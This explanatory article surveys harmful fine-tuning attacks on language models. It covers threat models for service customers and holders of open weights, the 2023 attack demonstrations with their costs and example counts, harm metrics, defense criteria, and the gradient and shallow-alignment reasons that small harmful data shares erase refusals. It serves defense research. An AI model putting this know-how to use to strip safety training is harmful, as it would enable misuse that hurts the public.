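# Harmful fine-tuning attacks on open-weight language models: partially and fully malicious datasets

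## Safety training, fine-tuning and the harmful fine-tuning attack

A harmful fine-tuning attack further trains a safety-trained language model on data that makes it comply with harmful requests. For example, a model that refused to help plan a fraud before the attack will help afterward, without any clever wording in the request. The attacker needs only a set of example conversations in which an assistant does what it should refuse to do, and a way to train the model on them.

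A harmful fine-tuning attack can use a partially or fully malicious dataset. For a partially malicious dataset, the attacker mixes a few harmful examples into ordinary data, such as school mathematics problems with worked solutions. In a fully malicious dataset, every example is harmful. A partially malicious dataset suits an attacker who has to submit the data to someone else's training service. An attacker who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, can use a fully malicious one.

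### How a model learns to refuse

A language model's developer first pretrains it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining alone does not make the model useful or safe. If a user asks a model that has only been pretrained how to forge a prescription, it may well continue with something that looks like an answer, because its training text contained passages of that kind.

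So developers train the model again, this time on how it should behave. The two most common techniques are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give, including refusals for harmful prompts. In RLHF, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns from their comparisons to score any answer, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Llama 2-Chat 13B, a chat model from Meta, went through five rounds of such training on about 100,000 examples, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Shadow Alignment*.

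Supervised fine-tuning is also the attacker's usual tool, so it is worth writing down. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user message uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ. Training starts from the existing weights θ and looks for a change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the target answer, given the text before it. An example adds 4.6 to the sum if that probability is 0.01, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9. In each training step, the optimizer takes a small batch of examples, computes which change to the weights would make their answers more probable, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

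The formula does not depend on the content of the target answer aᵢ. Training makes answers like aᵢ more likely, whether they are refusals or instructions for committing fraud. The same procedure can therefore be used for safety training or to undo it, depending on the target answers.

The attack also leads the model to answer harmful questions that were never in the training data, which the explanation so far does not account for. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tracked this effect in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, using a version of Llama 2 7B that they had safety-trained themselves. As they trained it on purely harmful data, the loss (the quantity in the formula above) fell both on those examples and on harmful examples they had held back. Training on SST2, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels, had no such effect.

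Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory when there are 70 billion of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and adds a side path, so that the output becomes

h = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices, and training changes only those. B starts at zero, so the side path contributes nothing at first and the model begins with its old behaviour. The saving is easy to work out. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 16 (the narrow dimension of A and B), the two added matrices have 131,072 between them, less than 1 percent. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, add that storing the frozen weights at lower precision brings a 70-billion-parameter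 model down to roughly 70 to 80 gigabytes of graphics memory at 8 bits per weight, and to as little as 35 at 4 bits. The trained side path, or adapter, is a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model, much like a plug-in.

### Open weights and fine-tuning services

There are two ways to access a model for fine-tuning. One is through a fine-tuning service, which keeps the model on the provider's machines. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting model through an interface but never receives the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting they could change.

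An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Meta's Llama models are the standard example in this research. The person who downloads one chooses the data, method, settings and number of attempts, and no provider inspects these choices. A service can withdraw a customer's model if it turns out to be dangerous, but as Lermen and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall released weights.

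### What separates the attack from jailbreaks and backdoors

Huang and colleagues define harmful fine-tuning by the data, regardless of the user's motive. The harmful ratio, p, is the share of the user's dataset that is harmful, from 0 to 1, and the rest is ordinary. A customer who scraped a web forum without reading it could therefore damage a model's refusals by accident, though "attack" is a poor description of that case.

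Unlike a harmful fine-tuning attack, a jailbreak prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its wording gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse, but the model still refuses the next user who asks plainly. After a harmful fine-tuning attack, the model answers the plain request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and excludes attacks that work through the input alone from its survey.

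Backdoors are more closely related to harmful fine-tuning, since an attacker can install one by fine-tuning. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues built one in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its answers to harmful prompts received the worst possible rating 63.3 percent of the time with the trigger and 4.2 percent of the time without it. Their ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack on the same model reached 91.8 percent without a trigger. Li and colleagues note that the categories can overlap, because one training run may both plant a trigger and weaken refusals generally.

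### Measuring the damage

The most common metric is the harmful score, which is the percentage of a fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model flags as harmful. A moderation model is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless, and it makes mistakes. When Huang and colleagues checked one widely used moderation model, it missed 7.71 percent of harmful items and wrongly flagged 3.64 percent of harmless ones.

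Papers also use similar names for different measures, so a score of 4 is alarming in one paper and excellent in another. Qi and colleagues' "harmfulness score" is an average rating from 1 to 5, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers rated 5. Other researchers instead search the answers for stock refusal phrases.

There is a deeper problem, which is that a harmful-looking answer need not help anyone do harm. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ran into it when they tried to reproduce a jailbreak that consisted of translating the question into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4. The answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues responded with a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts, in six categories of misuse, and a language-model judge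 that scores each answer as follows:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0. The other two are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content. The judge's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from five human labelers. A ranking based on searching for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to run opposite to the labelers' ranking. This comparison tested jailbreak prompts rather than fine-tuning attacks, but the difference between a model's willingness and its ability to help with a harmful request applies to both.

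Two further measures are task accuracy and general capability. Task accuracy is how often the model is correct on the benign task the dataset is meant to teach, which is what an honest customer pays for. General capability is performance on broad benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. An attacker wants general capability to stay high, because a model that can no longer write working code is little help in writing malware.

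A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A researcher attacks a model and then gives it 100 harmful prompts. The model refuses 10, and the moderation model flags the other 90 answers, for a harmful score of 90. A StrongREJECT judge rates each of those 90 answers 1 out of 5 for specificity and 2 out of 5 for convincingness, because they stay on topic and sound nasty but contain nothing a criminal could act on. Rescaled, the ratings are 0 and 0.25, so each answer scores 0.125, and the average over all 100 prompts is 0.11. MMLU accuracy has also dropped from 60 percent to 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The attack almost completely succeeded as measured by the harmful score, but the resulting model is nearly useless to the attacker even though it rarely refuses. If the judge had given fours for both qualities, the harmful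 score would still be 90, but the StrongREJECT average would be 0.68.

The same gap can mislead anyone evaluating a defense. If a defense ruins the model as soon as someone attacks it, the harmful score may stay high even though the attacker has gained nothing.

### BeaverTails

Much of the data behind these scores comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 question-answer pairs with safety labels, built on 16,851 different prompts. Crowdworkers judged each pair against 14 categories of harm, from privacy violation to terrorism, and marked about 55 percent of the pairs unsafe. They ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a clear and accurate answer to a criminal question could count as both helpful and very harmful. Huang and colleagues tabulate 38 defenses, 16 of which used BeaverTails as a source of harmful data, far more than used any other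 dataset.

Researchers often use the BeaverTails dataset for several purposes in one experiment. They take harmful examples from it for the attack, refusals for the safety training and prompts for the test, then score the answers with a moderation model that Ji and colleagues trained on the same dataset. Huang and colleagues insist on different examples for each purpose, since testing a defense on attack data already used to build it proves little. Separate examples from one dataset still resemble each other, so a good result on them may not carry over to harmful data from elsewhere.

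The first release has about 30,000 pairs. Ji and colleagues generated its answers with Alpaca-7B, a small early instruction-following model, and the answers average 61 words. A model fine-tuned on such text learns to comply but can pick up little expertise from it, so any competence it shows afterwards probably comes from pretraining.

### The demonstrations of 2023

Three papers in October 2023 drew attention to the problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat 7B on 10, 50 or 100 explicitly harmful examples for five epochs, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions that did not overlap with the training data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent. Llama's rate rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with ten examples, which took five optimizer steps, and to about 80 percent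 with fifty or a hundred. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes to the model". The speed of the attack makes this inference reasonable but does not demonstrate the mechanism.

Qi and colleagues also tested fine-tuning without an attacker. They fine-tuned the same two models for one epoch on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, and the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, weakened safety somewhat less. These effects were much smaller than those a handful of explicitly harmful examples could produce. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training to be helpful may work against refusing, but they did not settle the question.

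Yang and colleagues attacked only open-weight models, fine-tuning eight from five organizations on 100 harmful question-answer pairs each. They tested the models on 200 questions from three categories of harm that they had left out of the training data. The models gave violating answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of the questions before the attack, and to between 98 and 99.5 percent after it. Two annotators rated 76 percent of the attacked Llama 2-Chat 13B's answers as extremely harmful. That model also kept most of its general ability, with its average over six general benchmarks falling only from 55.8 to 55.1.

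Lermen and colleagues showed that large models are vulnerable too. Using LoRA on a single GPU, for less than $200, they cut the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest model in its family, from 744 to 5 on a benchmark of 783 harmful requests. Counting refusals does not measure the quality of the answers, but MMLU accuracy held up (0.62 before, 0.63 after), so the model kept its general ability. They withheld the dataset as a precaution and did not publish its size.

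The price has since fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. It also reports that newer methods are faster still. Later models are vulnerable too. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5 to 95.5 percent by training on 100 harmful pairs for five epochs.

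Apart from the benign-data runs, all three of the 2023 demonstrations used wholly harmful training sets, and the two whose sizes are public were tiny. Much of the later defense research instead assumed a mixture of harmful and benign data, although some defenses address attackers who train on harmful data alone. Huang and colleagues describe the standard problem as one in which a service provider's customer uploads such a mixture, and they give the defender two goals: keep the harmful score low, and let the customer's model learn its task as well as it would have without the defense. The second goal presupposes a benign task, which the harmful-example attacks of 2023 did not have.

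## The service customer and the holder of the weights

Whether a defense works depends on what the attacker can do. A threat model is a description of the attacker's goal and of what the attacker and defender can each do. Research on harmful fine-tuning mostly uses two threat models, in which the attacker is either a customer of a fine-tuning service or a holder of the model's weights.

### The customer of a fine-tuning service

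In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the customer chooses the contents of the upload, including the harmful ratio p, but not the training algorithm or its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the number of epochs. This slightly simplifies real services, since OpenAI's let Qi and colleagues set the number of epochs. The provider can filter or alter the data and change the training. It also has two datasets for building a defense, one pairing harmful prompts with refusals and the other with harmful answers.

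Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, write the upload as a mixture:

D_user = (1 − p) D_B + p D_H

D_B is the distribution of ordinary task examples and D_H the distribution of harmful ones. With p = 0.05, an upload of 1,000 examples contains about 50 harmful ones. The attacker that Akram and colleagues describe wants a model that gives harmful answers on request and still performs the stated task, so that a provider who checks only task accuracy notices nothing. Their defender is much weaker than the survey's. It controls the safety training but never sees the customer's data and does not know p, so it cannot use methods that change the customer's training run. "The service setting" therefore covers defenders with quite different powers.

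A customer may attack a model that stays on the provider's servers because they want the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that a customer might also want to frame the provider by corrupting the model and eliciting something illegal from it, leaving the provider liable. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defense for this setting, also places complete responsibility for safety on the provider, because the provider hosts the fine-tuned model.

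The survey treats accidents as more common than deliberate attacks but gives no figures. Some papers, such as *Antibody* (2026), allow for both cases. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) assumes a deliberate attacker who chooses the proportion and content of the harmful data.

The customer's intent affects the defense but not the training itself. A careless customer does not disguise harmful examples or resubmit them in a better disguise after a rejection, and would probably welcome their removal.

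### The holder of the weights

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe an attacker who controls the data, the objective, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The defender acts once, before release, and cannot respond to what the attacker does afterward. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, note that such an attacker can also modify the architecture and how the model generates answers. They point out that someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open model. *SDD* (2025) concludes that any constraint on this attacker's data or training is useless and that the defense must be in the model before release.

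The holder of the weights can also make repeated attempts. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand modification, represents this by running 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, then reporting the most harmful result that stays within a limit on lost capability. If a defense holds under 90 percent of the settings an attacker might pick, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the exact figure means little. Still, a defense's average performance is much more reassuring to a provider who chooses the settings than to a developer about to publish the weights.

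Rosati and colleagues assume this attacker has too little computing power to train a capable model from scratch, since anyone who could do that would not need the released model. They regard an attacker with that much computing power as a problem for controls on computing power.

Some release plans fall between the two threat models. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider who releases most of the weights for free use but protects a small safety-critical part, for instance by encrypting it. The attacker has a fully malicious dataset and complete control over training the exposed weights, and wants to keep the model's benign abilities. The paper excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that these require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Its experiments also cover only small budgets, on the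 order of 100 harmful examples and a single GPU. Nothing prevents the excluded attacks in an ordinary open-weight release, so good results in this setting do not carry over to models that anyone can download whole.

### Data, control and what the attacker keeps

Each threat model includes assumptions about the data, who controls the training, and what the attacker wants to preserve. These assumptions can vary independently.

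The harmful ratio p is the proportion of fine-tuning examples that are harmful. It does not measure the strength of the attack, because it does not show how many harmful examples there are. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, p was 1. A 1,000-example upload with p = 0.05 contains 50 harmful examples, five times as many, although 95 percent of the upload is harmless.

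Which defenses are possible depends on who controls training. Hossain and colleagues note that defenses applied during fine-tuning, and repairs made afterward, require someone in charge of the process. A developer can build an alignment-stage defense into the model beforehand, whether the attacker is a customer of a fine-tuning service or holds the weights. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested their alignment-stage defense, BECON, on Llama 2 7B in both settings and found that control over training also affects how hard the attack is to resist.

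The service test used 1,000 fine-tuning examples, some of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. With a quarter of the data harmful, the harmful score was 7.06 with BECON and 27.85 with ordinary safety training. The open-weight test used only harmful data and varied the training settings. The harmful score was 1.00 after 5 epochs and 52.50 after 100. Only the length of training, which is set by whoever controls the training, changed between those two runs, so the gap between 7.06 and 52.50 should not be attributed to the switch from mixed to fully harmful data.

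The customer in Akram and colleagues' threat model needs the fine-tuned model to perform the stated task well, because poor accuracy might reveal the attack. The holder of the weights has nobody to deceive but usually wants a capable model. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the model produces harmful content but has lost its fluency, coherence or usefulness. Hossain and colleagues only accept attacks that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10 percent, though they acknowledge that an attack can succeed without meeting this limit. Most service experiments report task accuracy, which doesn't measure general capability. A model could label film reviews perfectly after fine-tuning and be hopeless at writing code, so its task accuracy is weak evidence of how useful it would be to a criminal.

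### Four cases

Crossing the composition of the data with control over training gives four cases.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Partially malicious (p between 0 and 1) | A customer uploads 950 mathematics problems and 50 harmful examples, and the provider trains and hosts the model. | A developer trains a downloaded model on an old forum archive, unaware that some of its answers are harmful. |
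| Fully malicious (p = 1) | A customer uploads ten harmful examples and nothing else, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. | An attacker trains a downloaded model on 100 harmful question-answer pairs, as Yang and colleagues did with eight models. |

Most of the defense literature on the service problem studies mixed uploads. Examples include *Antibody*, *Surgery*, the defense by Akram and colleagues, and earlier methods such as *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

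Research on open-weight safeguards concentrates on fully malicious data. Zloczower and colleagues use only harmful examples in their attacks. Hossain and colleagues take several attacks that other researchers designed to get a small amount of harmful data past a service's moderation, and rerun them with 100 percent harmful data because someone who holds the weights faces no moderation. Rosati and colleagues define the attack as training on a harmful dataset, whether the attacker holds the weights or pays for access to a service, but they are most concerned with cases where the defender does not control the training.

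Early demonstrations featured customers who uploaded only harmful examples, but defense researchers have since given this case less attention, probably in part because providers reacted. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and others began screening customers' datasets after the first attacks, which limited what an undisguised harmful upload could achieve.

The developer with the contaminated archive is the most neglected of the four. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering, but they simulate accidents by fine-tuning on harmless data, so p is 0. This developer also does not fit neatly into the usual division of defenses, because the company that released the model has no control over the training, yet the person who does would like the model to stay safe. A defense that changes the fine-tuning procedure could work on open weights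 here if the developer knows about it and uses it, whereas a deliberate attacker would leave it out.

Deliberate attackers can also fine-tune open weights on a mix of harmful and benign examples. A wholly harmful dataset, however, seems very unlikely to have been assembled by accident.

### Can the provider separate the harmful examples?

If a provider could find every harmful example in an upload, it could delete them and train on the rest, so defenses for mixed data usually assume that it can't find them all. *Booster*, *Panacea* (2025) and *Surgery* call the harmful and benign data "inseparable". *Lisa* makes the weaker claim that they "cannot be easily separated", and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) similarly says that they "cannot be easily distinguished".

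The strong version, that harmful and harmless examples are inseparable, is hard to defend if taken literally. If a provider screens an upload of 950 harmless and 50 harmful examples with a filter that has the error rates Huang and colleagues measured for one moderation model (7.71 percent of harmful items missed, 3.64 percent of harmless ones flagged), the filter would remove about 46 harmful and 35 harmless examples. That would leave about 4 harmful examples among roughly 919, reducing the harmful ratio from 0.05 to about 0.004.

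The weaker version has better support. Akram and colleagues argue that a filter can miss harmful examples that an attacker has concealed, and an error rate measured on ordinary examples doesn't show how often that happens. They add that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a provider from inspecting everything, and that data with no overtly harmful content can still weaken a model's safety. Inseparability is therefore best understood as a worst case for testing whether the rest of the defense holds if the filter fails. It is a poor description of what providers can do, and the survey's threat model explicitly allows them to filter.

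The assumption also no longer matters when every example is harmful. The same filter would flag about 923 of 1,000 harmful examples, compared with about 36 in a clean upload of that size and about 81 in the mixed one. The provider can then reject the whole job instead of deciding which examples to keep. With open weights, no provider filters the data, and the question of which examples to keep arises only for someone like the developer with the forum archive, who can screen the data personally.

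### What a successful defense has to do

Rosati and colleagues set out four conditions for calling a model "immunized" against harmful fine-tuning: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. They treat trainability as optional.

Resistance concerns how harmful the model becomes during the attack. Let f measure harmfulness, let φ be the most harm the defender will accept, and let M*ₜ be the defended model after t steps of training on harmful data. Strong resistance requires

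f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t

so the model stays acceptable however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance only requires that the model take many steps to pass φ, ideally more than the attacker can afford. How much this is worth depends on the price of a step. *Badllama 3* put the cost of stripping the safety training from an 8-billion-parameter model at under $0.50. If a defense multiplied the number of steps by 100 and the cost rose in proportion, the attacker would pay about $50.

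Stability means that, before any attack, the defended model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. Rosati and colleagues add that the defense should not make the model easier to jailbreak.

A defense generalizes if it works against harmful data the defender did not have. In the in-domain version, the defender and the attacker use different examples of the same kind of harm. In the harder cross-domain version, a defense built with toxic text, for example, has to resist an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* avoids simulated harmful datasets altogether because an attacker's data is difficult to anticipate.

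Trainability means the defended model can still learn a harmless task in about as many steps as an undefended one. Rosati and colleagues make it optional because a model that nobody can retrain would still be safe from harmful fine-tuning. They recommend it anyway because honest users who wanted to train the model would otherwise have a reason to break the defense.

BECON shows that stability and trainability need separate tests. Nguyen and colleagues found that their defense left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged (45.14 percent against 45.66 for the undefended model) but reduced stability on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 76.30 to 71.74 percent. Its effect on trainability depended on the task. When they fine-tuned both models on harmless data, the defended one did better at classifying news articles (88.47 percent against 84.10) and worse at school mathematics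 (15.97 against 18.17).

Terminology varies across the literature. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses "stability" for performance on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call "trainability".

The four conditions also do not cover how capable the model is after an attack, because stability applies before the attack and resistance measures only harmfulness. A defense that ruins the model when it is attacked may therefore fail the resistance condition yet succeed by the standard of Zloczower and colleagues. With open weights, evaluators have to judge resistance together with capability after the attack.

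A service that receives mixed uploads needs a defense that preserves trainability, because customers pay for a model that learns their task. Weak resistance may be enough, since the provider decides how long training lasts. If the provider always stops at 500 steps, a defense that holds for 1,000 is as good as a permanent one. The defense must still generalize, because the provider does not know what harmful data will arrive.

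If a customer uploads a wholly harmful dataset, there is no benign task to learn, so trainability does not matter for that job. The provider could refuse the job, or run it and discard the result. The base model must still remain stable and trainable because other customers use it.

The developer with the contaminated archive needs a model that resists harmful fine-tuning under ordinary training settings, whatever the archive contains. The defense will be used only if the model still trains well, because a developer who finds that a model learns badly will download a different one.

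If an attacker has the weights and a fully malicious dataset, resistance has to last for as long as the attacker is willing to train, under settings the defender did not choose. Generalization is also harder, because the attacker can pick a kind of harm that the defender never considered. Trainability does not help stop this attacker, but the model still needs it because honest developers download the same weights to train on their own data.

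## Partially malicious datasets: how a small harmful share removes refusals

When a dataset mixes harmful examples into an ordinary task, fine-tuning minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

L(θ) = (1 − p) L_B(θ) + p L_H(θ)

L_B is the average loss on the benign examples, L_H is the average loss on the harmful ones, and p is the harmful ratio. At p = 0.05, the benign loss has 19 times the weight of the harmful loss.

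Benign examples in the dataset usually don't stop the model from learning from the harmful ones, because it can fit both. A model can label film reviews correctly and also explain how to commit fraud, since no single prompt requires both. If some setting of the weights makes the loss small on both kinds of examples, the optimizer can move toward it whenever the harmful share p is above 0. A smaller p slows the learning of harmful behavior, so the attack then depends on whether training lasts long enough.

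### Why benign examples rarely cancel harmful ones

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so the optimizer moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_B and g_H be the gradients of the benign and harmful losses. In plain gradient descent, one small step with learning rate η changes the harmful loss by approximately

ΔL_H ≈ −η [p‖g_H‖² + (1 − p) g_H · g_B]

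The first term in the brackets always lowers the harmful loss. The effect of the second depends on the dot product of the two gradients, g_H · g_B. If the gradients are unrelated, this product is zero, and the harmful loss falls at p times the rate it would under purely harmful training. At p = 0.05, twenty steps on the mixture then lower it about as much as one step on harmful data alone.

Benign data could stop the attack if its gradient pointed far enough the other way. The harmful loss stops falling when

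cos(g_H, g_B) ≤ −[p / (1 − p)] × ‖g_H‖ / ‖g_B‖

where the cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). If the gradients are equally long and p = 0.05, a cosine of −0.053 is enough. That is very mild opposition, so the success of small harmful shares depends on an empirical fact, which is that ordinary tasks seldom oppose harmful training even this much.

While fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from refusal examples with the gradients from harmful, mathematics and coding data. The harmful gradient strongly opposed the refusal gradient. For mathematics and code, the cosine similarity with the refusal gradient oscillated around zero and often fell below it, so these tasks seldom protected refusals and sometimes helped to erode them. In the few cases where the cosine was positive, the examples would have reinforced safety.

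*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) compared whole weight changes instead of single gradients, in one type of weight matrix. After 25 steps of training the same model, the changes from benign instruction data had cosines of 0.11 and 0.29 with the changes from two harmful datasets. The changes from the two harmful datasets had a cosine of only 0.26 with each other. The benign and harmful changes showed no sign of opposing each other, though some of their similarity may come from the LoRA initialization that all the runs shared.

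The balance also shifts toward the harmful examples during training. Once the model labels film reviews almost perfectly, the gradient of the benign loss shrinks toward zero, so it contributes little even with a weight of 0.95. Harmful examples that the model has not yet learned still produce sizeable gradients.

Refusal may also be unusually easy to change. Zhang and colleagues broke each gradient into directions and found that the ten largest accounted for 85 percent of the refusal gradient's squared size in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 45 percent for mathematics and 35 percent for code. If refusal depends on a few directions, harmful examples about different crimes can all push along the same ones, and their effects add up. However, refusals tend to be worded alike, so some of this concentration may come from the similarity of the examples.

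### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that current safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, and they call this shallow safety alignment.

In one test, Llama 2-Chat 7B began its answers to 96.1 percent of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time. When researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1 percent, so a model without safety training could look almost as safe as the chat model.

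They also compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position of a harmful answer, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The arithmetic of text generation shows why such a shortcut can work. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

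Safety training can make the product very small by reducing only the first factor, the probability of the opening token. The second factor, the probability of the rest of the response given that opening, can stay the same.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also acts most strongly on the opening of the answer. Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001 and each later token a probability of 0.5, for losses of 6.9 and 0.7. Training pushes up a target token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability. That factor is 0.999 for the opening token, 0.5 for each later token, and only 0.01 for a token in a benign answer that the model already predicts with probability 0.99. Early in training, a harmful example can therefore produce a much larger gradient than a benign one, so the harmful share p understates the influence of harmful examples.

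When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, losses and gradients were largest at the first few token positions, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two optimizer steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The training data contained no benign examples, but harmful examples in a mixture produce the same per-token gradients, weighted by their share of the data, p.

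In another experiment, the researchers changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. The attack's success rate was then 4.6 percent instead of 88.9 percent, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation between token position and gradient size. However, the explanation has limits. Training the model to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening extended its safety deeper into the answer, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break that safety, though often less completely. Harmful examples supply gradients for every token of the answer, so they can also undo refusals that begin later in it.

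*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It presents a model that assesses the request before answering, with its divergence from the unaligned version spread across that assessment. Spreading out the divergence removes an obvious weak point, but does not by itself show that the model resists fine-tuning.

### Forgetting refusals and recovering harmful answers

Huang and colleagues measured how a model changes internally as p rises. They safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples for 50 epochs, until its loss on them was nearly zero. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly SST2 film reviews with a varying share of harmful examples from BeaverTails. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy without safety training in the same way.

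The harmful score of both models rose substantially as the harmful ratio p increased. Safety training gave some resistance at low ratios but failed once p was high enough. The attack succeeded even though the researchers used a low learning rate, which they chose partly to avoid greatly increasing the harmful score.

Huang and colleagues found that alignment loss and embedding drift rose along with the harmful score. Alignment loss is the model's loss on the refusals from its own safety training, so an increase means the model assigns those refusals a lower probability. In the copy without safety training, this loss started high and stayed there. Embedding drift is the distance between the model's hidden embeddings of the safety-training prompts and answers before and after fine-tuning. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that an attention layer outputs to represent the text. The drift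 grew with p, more steeply in the model with safety training than in the copy without it.

They suggest drift is a plausible cause of the lost refusals. The measurements are consistent with that, but any change that grows with p would correlate with the harmful score, whether or not it caused the increase. The copy without safety training also drifted, although it had no refusals to lose.

The alignment loss shows that the model loses its refusals. In an earlier experiment from the same survey, training on harmful data also lowered the loss on harmful answers the model had not seen. The two effects may need different remedies, since retraining the model on refusals would address the first but might not suppress the harmful answers it has recovered.

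### Ratio, count and exposure

The outcome depends on the harmful count and exposure as well as the harmful ratio p. The harmful count is the number of distinct harmful examples, or pN for a dataset of N examples. Exposure is the number of times the model is trained on a harmful example, or pN multiplied by the number of epochs.

A dataset of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1 contains 100 harmful ones. Training for 20 epochs uses each of them 20 times, so the exposure is 2,000. The table compares this case with three others, the last being the smallest 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

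| Dataset size | Harmful ratio | Harmful count | Epochs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The first dataset is 90 percent benign, but it exposes the model to harmful examples 40 times as often as the entirely harmful dataset in the last row.

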